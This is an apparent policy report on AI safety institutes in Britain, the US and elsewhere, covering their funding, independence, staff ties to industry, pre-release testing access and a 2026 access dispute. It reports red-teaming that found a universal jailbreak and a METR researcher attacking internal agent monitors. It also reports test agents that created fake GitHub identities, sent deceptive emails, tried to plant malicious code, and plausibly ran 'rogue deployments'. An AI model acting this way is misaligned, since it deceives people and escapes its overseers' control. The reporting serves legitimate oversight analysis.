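Canada's government can receive secret material from its allies, but it could not easily pass it to an academic working on a CIFAR grant, because universities have difficulty with classified work. The government could therefore receive a warning that never reaches the people best able to understand it.

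For now, ten members can share methods and public results, but governments will share confidential findings mainly in pairs that already trust each other. Even that trust is fragile, as AISI found when it went 17 days without new American models.

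## Who pays for these bodies, and how independent are they?

Taxpayers pay for nearly all the work of state-backed institutes. This funding protects the institutes from AI companies better than from politicians, who set their budgets and, in Britain and the United States, control who leads them. Independence from industry is harder to judge, because the institutes and the companies whose models they test compete for the same few specialists.

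### What governments have promised and provided

Published budget figures don't always show what these bodies spent. A British minister may promise money for years ahead. An American law may "authorize" a sum, which only permits Congress to provide it later in a separate spending law, called an appropriation.

AISI has the largest known budget of the national institutes. According to DSIT, the government has promised it £240 million from the research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the chancellor added £120 million in October. If the extra money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

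AISI's actual spending is harder to find. The department's breakdown for 2025–26 lists £152 million for ARIA, the arm's-length research funder, but has no entry for AISI. AISI's costs probably fall under the £198 million for digital, broadcasting and media work, a category that also covers broadband. ARIA also publishes its own accounts, which AISI, as a directorate of a ministry, does not have to do.

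Congress allotted CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). People often confuse this with the $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes a passage from the statement accompanying the spending law that gives "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

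Members of both parties consider this too little. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved in June 2026, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount, Roll Call reported. In July he again said CAISI needed close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money but did not endorse a figure. Even if the bill passed, CAISI would get no extra money until Congress appropriated it.

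The EU AI Office has no comparable annual figure. The European Commission moved €46.5 million from existing budgets to set it up in 2024, but that is not the office's yearly cost, because its officials are on the Commission's payroll. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced A$29.9 million to establish its own. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026), Australian MP Kate Chaney called for A$100 million a year instead, pointing out that this would be a tiny part of the A$735 billion federal budget.

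| Body | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | Promised |
| AISI | £120 million more | Announced October 2026 | Promised |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
| CAISI | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorization |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up, from 2024 | Moved from existing budgets |
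| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Promised |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Announced late 2025 | Promised |
| ARIA, for comparison | £152 million | 2025–26 | Spent |

### What each source of money exposes a body to

CAISI depends on an annual appropriation, and fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without one. Six weeks later the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft. A stopgap law keeps agencies open until 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, describes the amounts after that date as unsettled. When Congress misses such a deadline, much of the government closes, as it did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, when NIST had to send many of its staff home. CAISI therefore has to recruit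 people from well-paid jobs without knowing its own budget for the coming year.

Congress's annual funding votes can also protect an agency's budget. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST several hundred million dollars more than President Trump had requested. But the administration could still stop CAISI from publishing its reports.

The British government has fixed departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029–30 (DSIT, 2026). AISI's £240 million is research money, so it should fall under the longer settlement. This makes it easier to offer two-year contracts and order computing power in advance.

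The settlement is not guaranteed. The same plans warned that the department might change its allocations during the year, as ministers decided where to move unspent money. An institute that cannot hire as fast as it planned is an obvious source of such money. Parliament votes on totals for a whole department, so ministers could cut AISI's share without asking MPs. The breakup of DSIT in July made the budget more uncertain, because AISI now has to compete for money with the Cabinet Office's other commitments.

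Philanthropic grants pay for much of the testing that non-profits do, and donors sometimes also support work inside government. Donors can act faster than a legislature and pay for research that no minister wants. But they tend to fund work on the dangers that already worry them, and their grants usually last only a few years. A public body that accepts a grant may appear to have adopted the donor's agenda. Politico raised this concern in 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by a co-founder of Facebook, was indirectly paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

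Company fees threaten a body's independence least when the law makes every company pay. The US Food and Drug Administration gets close to half of its budget from fees on makers of drugs, medical devices, tobacco and other products, who cannot avoid them by choosing a more lenient regulator. Even so, Congress renews the drug fees every five years after the agency negotiates targets with the industry, such as how quickly to review new drugs. Voluntary fees are riskier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities and could take their business to whichever agency gave the best ratings. A state institute that charged AI companies for optional tests would have the same problem, though AISI and CAISI do not depend on such fees.

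Free computing or model credits raise a similar difficulty. In October the Treasury announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and said OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in model credits. Credits probably cost a company less than their stated value, and a lab that builds its methods around one company's models will find it hard to switch. The lab is separate from AISI, so the companies are not funding the body that tests their models. But if AISI published something damaging about either company, the ministers responsible for AISI would have to weigh a large donation when deciding how to respond. Early access to models is also a kind of gift, and AISI cannot buy it elsewhere.

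### How researchers measure independence

Political scientists have studied independence mostly in central banks and regulators. The best-known measure of formal independence for regulators is an index that Fabrizio Gilardi introduced in 2002, adapting an earlier one for central banks. It contains about 20 questions in five groups:

- the head of the agency, including the length of the term, who makes the appointment and who can end it;
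- the members of the board, with much the same questions;
- relations with government and parliament, including whether the law declares the agency independent and who can overturn its decisions;
- money and organisation, including where the budget comes from and who controls staffing;
- regulatory powers, and whether the agency shares them with a ministry.

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. For instance, a term of more than eight years for the head scores 1, and no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi averages the scores within each of the five groups and then averages the five results.

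A simple average gives a rule on whether the head may hold another job the same weight as a rule on dismissal. In *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (2012), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop instead used a statistical model that estimates how much each legal provision reveals about an agency's overall independence and weights it accordingly. Examiners use similar models to find which questions best separate strong students from weak ones.

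Researchers often measure how independent an agency is in practice by the turnover of its heads, reasoning that a head who leaves early or whenever the government changes was probably not independent of it. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Hanretty and Koop compared agencies' formal rules with this kind of evidence and found that those with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

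Other research has found a weaker link between formal and actual independence. Martino Maggetti (2007) studied a small group of European regulators in detail and concluded that the first was neither necessary nor sufficient for the second. An agency's age and its ties to similar agencies abroad also mattered. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2015) examined more than 700 senior appointments to regulators in 16 western European countries and found that people with links to a governing party were more likely to get these jobs when the agency had more legal independence.

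These results are compatible. A rule against dismissal makes it harder for ministers to control an agency's head, which gives them more reason to appoint a sympathetic one. Formal rules help to predict conduct, but a government determined to control an agency can often do so in ways the rules do not cover.

### Scoring four bodies

The table scores AISI, CAISI, the EU AI Office and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) on six yes-or-no questions based loosely on Gilardi's, with one point for each "yes". The OBR, which Parliament put into law in 2011, produces the official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own targets for borrowing and debt.

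| Question | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | OBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does legislation set out its duties? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the law give its head a fixed term? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the law limit the reasons for removing its head? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the law protect its work from political direction? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the legislature name a sum for it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
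| Can it publish its findings without approval from above? | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **6** |

The OBR has the clearest arrangements for funding and independence. Its chair serves a five-year term, and the chancellor can appoint or dismiss the chair only with the consent of a committee of MPs. The 2011 act gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it carries out its main duty and requires it to publish its reports. It also has its own line in the Treasury's budget.

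Some of the other answers need more judgement. AISI's directors have the ordinary employment rights of civil servants, but the government can still move them to other posts. The same is true of the head of the EU AI Office, who is a Commission official. CAISI's single "yes" is generous, because the $10 million is a ceiling and appears in a statement that agencies normally follow but that is not law.

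PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISI's staff answer informally to a White House office. On this evidence, the article's description of CAISI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department" is misleading.

### What the scores miss

By these scores CAISI is slightly more independent than AISI, but their conduct in 2026 suggests that AISI is the more independent of the two. AISI kept publishing unwelcome findings about leading models, while CAISI stopped publishing reports on American ones. CAISI also lost two directors in four months, the second after three months in the post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Neither body has much legal protection, so the difference must come mainly from how each government has chosen to behave, and a new British prime minister could choose differently.

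Turnover has faults as a measure of independence too, because the reasons for departures matter more than the number. AISI has also changed directors several times, but one of them, Oliver Ilott, went on to a more senior job in the same government. Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the OBR in December 2025, well before his term ended, after the OBR accidentally published its budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech. Counting his departure would make the OBR look less independent, even though a technical failure led to it.

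A full score does not guarantee that anyone will use a body's work. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without asking the OBR for a forecast, even though the OBR still had all its legal protections. Parliament later changed the law so that ministers could not bypass the OBR in this way.

The EU AI Office gets only one point, although it can demand access to models and the Commission can fine companies based on its work. Including Gilardi's last group of questions, on regulatory powers, would raise its score. The Office is also part of the Commission, which the EU treaties bar from taking instructions from any national government. A French minister who disliked one of the Office's investigations could lobby the Commission but could not order it to stop. The score does not reflect this protection because the six questions make no distinction between the Commission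 and an ordinary ministry.

The six questions all concern control by politicians, and their largest omission is influence from industry. AISI's score would stay the same even if all its staff had come from one AI company and planned to return there.

### Staff who move between companies and government

People often move between these bodies and AI companies. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, both used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) is a running record of such moves for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

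The most prominent British case is Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister and became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then advised former ministers on new jobs, found no sign that the job was a reward for anything he had done in office (*Business Appointment Application*, 2025). His only formal meeting with Anthropic had been a round table with other companies, and he said he would give his pay to charity.

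ACOBA nevertheless saw a risk that Anthropic would appear to gain unfair access to government. It advised that, for two years after leaving office, Sunak should not lobby the British government for Anthropic, contact it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise Anthropic only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could never use privileged information from his time as prime minister.

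The two years began when he left office in July 2024. ACOBA gave its advice 14 months later, so the main restrictions lasted only about ten more months, until July 2026. ACOBA also had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025 and divided its work between other bodies.

Similar rules cover British civil servants, including AISI's staff, who may need permission to take a new job within two years of leaving. The rules are especially relevant to AISI because it hires many of its senior people for only 24 months. These specialists will soon be looking for work, and the companies that pay best for their skills are the ones whose models AISI tests.

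American law is stricter about money. It is a crime for a federal official to take a substantial part in a decision that affects the official's own finances, unless the government grants a waiver. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company must usually sell them or stay out of work that affects it. Giving up the shares may cost the researcher far more than CAISI could pay in salary, but if the researcher keeps them, a small office may have to do without its best expert on one of the few leading developers. Former officials may never represent an employer before the government on a specific matter in which they were substantially involved, and senior ones are also barred from contacting their former agency for one year.

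These rules apply to individuals, but officials higher up can also have conflicts of interest. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* claims that more than a quarter of the senior officials Trump appointed to CAISI's parent department have apparent conflicts. Public Citizen is a campaigning group, and the department covers everything from trade to fisheries, so the figure is weak evidence about AI policy. But a careful rule for CAISI's own testers would not help much if a conflicted official above them could decide what happened to their results.

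Politicians can also use concern about industry ties as an excuse to interfere, as the White House did when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI. A neutral recusal rule might have kept him out of decisions about the models of Anthropic, his former employer, and let him stay on as director.

### The case for and against fears of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry works harder than the public to influence its regulator because the industry gains a great deal from friendly regulation, while each member of the public loses only a little. The legal scholar James Kwak later described a subtler version, cultural capture, in which officials may come to share an industry's assumptions because they admire the people in it or have similar education and friends. This version fits AISI and CAISI better because neither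 makes rules that a company could shape in its favor, but both decide which dangers to test for and how alarming a result is.

The usual reply is that these bodies can't get the expertise they need any other way. A tester who has never seen how a company trains a frontier model may not know where the model's weaknesses are likely to be. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated AISI's access to talent as something to protect and strengthen. According to FedScoop, Kratsios told Congress that the people who could test models for CAISI could easily earn more in the private sector, so the government needed to attract them for limited periods.

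That is a good argument for hiring people from AI companies, but a weak one for letting them keep a financial interest in those companies or test a former employer's models. It also applies only to some of the work, because experts on viruses, chemical weapons or hacking mostly learned their skills elsewhere.

Policy also causes part of the shortage. Few people outside the large companies can study the most advanced models, because few universities can afford the computing power. Governments can partly change this. Britain has committed £1 billion to a twentyfold expansion of its public computing resource for AI research. In June the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make a similar American programme permanent. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, was worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. More public computing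 would widen the pool from which AISI and CAISI could recruit, though it would not quickly produce people with experience of training frontier models.

Research on other agencies suggests that the effect of the revolving door depends on what future employers reward. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had generally pursued cases more aggressively if they later joined private law firms, perhaps because this showed their skill.

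An AI tester who might later work for an AI company has a reason to look hard for serious flaws in its models, because finding them demonstrates a skill the company wants to hire. The tester also has a reason to avoid publishing those flaws in a way that embarrasses the company. If staff movement distorts AISI's work, it is therefore more likely to affect what AISI says in public than how hard its staff look for problems.

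AISI has published many unflattering findings about leading models, so its public record gives little support to the claim that companies have captured it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that critics allege capture too readily and should have to show that an industry turned policy away from the public interest. By that standard, there is no case against AISI yet. But outsiders cannot see which tests it decided not to run or which findings it agreed not to publish, and a captured tester would probably show its bias in those decisions.

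AISI has other ties to the companies. Anthropic and Amazon were partners in a research project on AI safeguards that AISI launched in July 2025, according to ACOBA's letter about Sunak. Such partnerships bring money and computing power to useful research, but they give AISI another reason to stay on good terms with companies it may have to criticise.

A proposal from Cavanaugh and Camilleri would create a different conflict of interest. They want AISI to help build Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check other companies' AI systems for a fee. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help set the standards that assurance companies must meet for sensitive government work, and its free software would lower their costs. AISI would then have a stake in the success of companies whose competence it might also need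 to question. The proposal reduces this conflict by leaving certification to a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service.

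## How do they test models they have no legal right to see?

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them, and a company can refuse or withdraw without breaking any law. A government can also discourage companies from giving access, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked American companies to withhold their new models from AISI.

### What the agreements promise

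The American institute signed its first access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which states what the parties intend to do but is usually not legally binding. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release and tell the companies how to make them safer. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

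The agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 also cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Most of what the public knows about these terms comes from announcements, and the Commerce Department removed some of those details from its website the same month. The announcements do not specify whether a company must give notice of a new model or explain why it is withholding one.

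Britain has published memoranda with all three leading developers, but they are mainly about matters other than access for testing. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out a shared wish to benefit from AI, and Anthropic said it focused on using Claude models in public services. In a July 2025 memorandum that was explicitly not legally binding, OpenAI promised to share more technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind's December 2025 agreement came closest to an access agreement because it offered AISI the company's own models and data, though for joint research rather than for testing before each release.

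Companies have sometimes been slow to provide the access they promised. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should help test models before release. Politico reported five months later that Anthropic had since released new models without letting AISI test them first, and that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given AISI access to their next models.

### What the testers get

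Ordinary customers use a model with the developer's safeguards switched on. Testers need more than this, because when a model refuses a question about a virus, they cannot tell whether it could have answered. They therefore want one version without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and one with safeguards, to see whether an attacker could get past them.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, summarises what Anthropic said in September 2025 that it gave government testers:

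- models at several stages of development;
- configurations that the public could not use;
- internal security information;
- early versions of its safeguards, with data from its classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

Classifier data shows testers how close a failed attack came to working. The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers connect to it. It also decides how much they can see, whereas the EU AI Office can legally demand access to a model, including its source code.

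The public terms do not guarantee testers any particular amount of time. The closest thing to a standard is an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order called for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release, but it made no provision for Britain.

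A month is plenty for some tests. AISI ran 122 hacking attempts with seven models in four days in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Studies with human volunteers take much longer. Companies also need time to fix what the testers find. A company that learns of a serious flaw the day before a launch must either delay the product or release it with the flaw.

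### Who sees the results

The developer needs the findings first, so it can fix a weakness before anyone else learns of it. Officials see the findings that bear on national security. The public sees what the developer includes in the safety document it publishes with a model, and anything the institute publishes itself.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own reports are most valuable when few others can examine the model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outsiders a government measurement to compare with the company's claims. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

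It is unclear how much say developers have over such reports. They have good reason to want to see drafts, which might reveal a trade secret or explain an attack that still works. But a company with a right to withhold dangerous details could also use that right to delay an embarrassing finding until after a launch.

### What testing has fixed

In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop two unreleased OpenAI products, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI said it received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses from AISI and responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining its classifiers. Testing started two months before the first product's release, so there was time to fix flaws and test again.

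Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with the two institutes. The testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works for many kinds of dangerous request, which got past the classifiers in a way that normal monitoring would have missed. Anthropic said it redesigned its safeguards rather than just blocking that technique.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and used it to learn how the system worked, but it found two serious security flaws only after the launch. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

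These accounts come from the companies, which choose which successes to describe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British government's own figures, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Neither source shows how many flaws a company knew about and did not fix.

### Why companies cooperate, and how that could affect the tester

Developers get free testing from scarce specialists, some of whom can draw on secret government knowledge that the companies cannot get elsewhere. Cooperating also helps a company argue that voluntary testing works and that legislation is unnecessary.

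A developer can have a legitimate reason to limit access, because outside testing can bring delay, bad publicity and the risk of a leak. Tests can also go badly wrong, as the hacking tests of July 2026 did. AISI had given the AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 attempts, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real project, but a human rejected it. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls, as Ticong reports.

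AISI has a reason to keep developers happy, because it will want to see their next models. Research on stock analysts suggests how this could distort its work. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto (2006) found that analysts who rated a company's shares favourably later made more accurate forecasts about it than less favourable analysts did, apparently because managers told them more. The advantage disappeared after an American rule in 2000 stopped companies from giving information to favoured analysts. AI developers face no such rule and can give early access to whichever testers they like.

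AISI gave some evidence against this worry in August 2026, when it disclosed an incident that embarrassed itself and two of its main suppliers, a few weeks before both companies released new models. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding to keep its access, though outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it had toned down the wording or delayed publication.

### How AISI lost access to new American models

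Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It is the same model as the generally released Fable 5.1, except that it lets approved users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic said only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

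By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that AISI had not been allowed to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American bodies had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) called this the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Politico's 2024 report suggests it had happened at least once before, when the institute was new.

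The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in Parliament, Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

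Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and explained the policy by saying "because they're American companies". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

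The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House would again let AISI test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan was due to give a speech the next day arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

### What remains unconfirmed

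The request's existence is fairly well established. Politico cited both the senior official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The date of the request is much less certain. Butcher writes that the White House acted in September, prompting Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released the model on September 1, so a request that affected testing before release almost certainly came in August or earlier.

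The American official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it is odd that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, unless American agencies had already finished with it. AISI also tested Mythos 5 in July, when that model too was restricted to selected American organisations. The policy may have been newer than the official implied, or officials may have applied it unevenly.

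Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. The White House request is the most likely reason, but Anthropic's pause in outside hacking tests after the July incident could have contributed. It is also uncertain whether AISI missed the models released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected those models with the request, but neither company confirmed the connection.

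Reports also differ on whether the White House gave an order. Butcher says it did, while the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls it a request. The companies could legally have ignored a request, but they might not have felt free to, since in June the Commerce Department had used an export order to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

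The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, counting from the model's release. Evidence of the reversal comes mainly from the Telegraph, as the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. It is also unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1 or only permission to see later models.

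### Would a legal power have helped?

AISI needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government, while the only government CAISI has to deal with is its own. The US government had already shown its influence over releases in June, when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model. OpenAI complied, although chief executive Sam Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

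Some observers expect this to get worse. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

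Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A legal duty would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to refuse the White House, since they could have said that British law left them no choice. It would also have made any exclusion of AISI public. The threat of losing sales would have mattered somewhat for a product with many British customers, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

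The main objection is that a foreign company could keep a model out of Britain. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so leaving it would cost a company less. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a law that applied only to models on the British market would not have covered it. Its successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also available only to vetted organisations. Such a law may therefore be least likely to cover the models that most need testing.

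A British law would also be weak against an American export order. If the US government forbade a company to show a model to foreigners, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's, and most of its staff and computers are in the United States. British powers would have helped against an informal request about a product on sale in Britain, but would have been of little use for Mythos 5.1.

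Britain's other source of influence is the quality of AISI's work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If AISI finds flaws that the smaller American office misses, shutting AISI out leaves American users less safe too. That argument may have helped Narayan in private, but it will work only while AISI remains better than the American testers and Washington wants to know what AISI finds.

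## What do independent research institutes do differently?

Independent research institutes choose their own subjects and can criticise ministers in public, which AISI and CAISI are badly placed to do. But independent institutes have no right to see state secrets, and those that test unreleased models need the developers' consent, as the state-backed institutes do.

### Three kinds of institute

METR, a non-profit evaluator based in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It began in 2022 as a project inside another non-profit and took its present name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR's *Why donate?* describes its best-known result, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years.

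METR gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which excludes many potential donors because many rich people who worry about AI work there. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it calls significant. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a record of its tax filing, shows that it spent $8.2 million in 2024. Its website now lists about 25 technical staff, roughly a quarter as many as AISI has.

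Other evaluators do charge companies. Apollo Research asks its clients to pay market rates because it believes evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo's *Our norms* promises that it will not accept fees that depend on the result, or any grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. Fees make an evaluator less dependent on donors, but they also put it under the same pressure as credit-rating agencies to please the companies that pay it.

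The Ada Lovelace Institute, a policy institute in London, studies the ethics of data and AI and consults the public about how they want governments to use and regulate the technology. It can do most of this without access to unreleased models. The economist Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, lists it as legally independent, with its own board. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, started the institute in 2018 and still supports it.

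The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, began studying threats to human survival, including advanced AI, in 2005, long before any government had an office for the subject. It belonged to the philosophy faculty, which froze the institute's fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. The university closed it in April 2024.

Wallsten argues that FHI closed because a centre with outside money and a higher profile than its host did not fit Oxford's way of managing departments. FHI also blamed friction with administrators. But Wallsten notes in an appendix that some accounts also cite controversies about FHI's director, so the cause is less clear than his main text suggests.

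| | METR | Ada Lovelace Institute | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | American non-profit | British institute with its own board | Part of an Oxford faculty |
| Main funders | Foundations and individuals | Nuffield Foundation | Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk and research funders |
| Company money | None, but free use of models | Core funding independent of industry | Relied mostly on philanthropy |
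| Size | $8.2 million spent in 2024 | £5 million for its first five years | About £1 million a year before 2018, then a grant of up to £13.3 million |

### What independence changes

Ministers cannot tell independent research institutes what to study. When Peter Kyle announced in 2025 that AISI would not focus on bias, the Ada Lovelace Institute could keep working on it. Donors have their own preferences, though, and Wallsten describes another pressure, on state and private bodies alike, to drift towards questions that are easy to answer. He thinks national institutes test models "because testing is measurable", and the same could be true of METR.

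In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR says one of its researchers also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. This goes beyond testing a product shortly before launch, because companies may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

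Handling confidential information makes METR more secretive than most charities. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

None of this gives METR access to government secrets. Lacking them matters less for its main subject, loss of control, than it would for biological weapons, on which AISI can consult defence scientists. A non-profit could obtain classified material under a government contract, as FFRDCs do, but it would then need permission to publish much of what it found.

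METR can publish without a minister's approval, but companies still have some influence over what it writes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of its work with the four companies, none of them could veto the report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some evaluations for approval. But each company could remove its own confidential information, and until it had agreed what METR could disclose, it could also withdraw without this being announced.

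METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. AISI has the same reasons to be tactful. METR still reached an unwelcome conclusion, that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to shut down.

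Institutes that do not need access have less reason to hold back criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, has publicly argued that voluntary testing is too weak a basis for AI safety. AISI's staff are civil servants and could not easily criticize government policy in this way.

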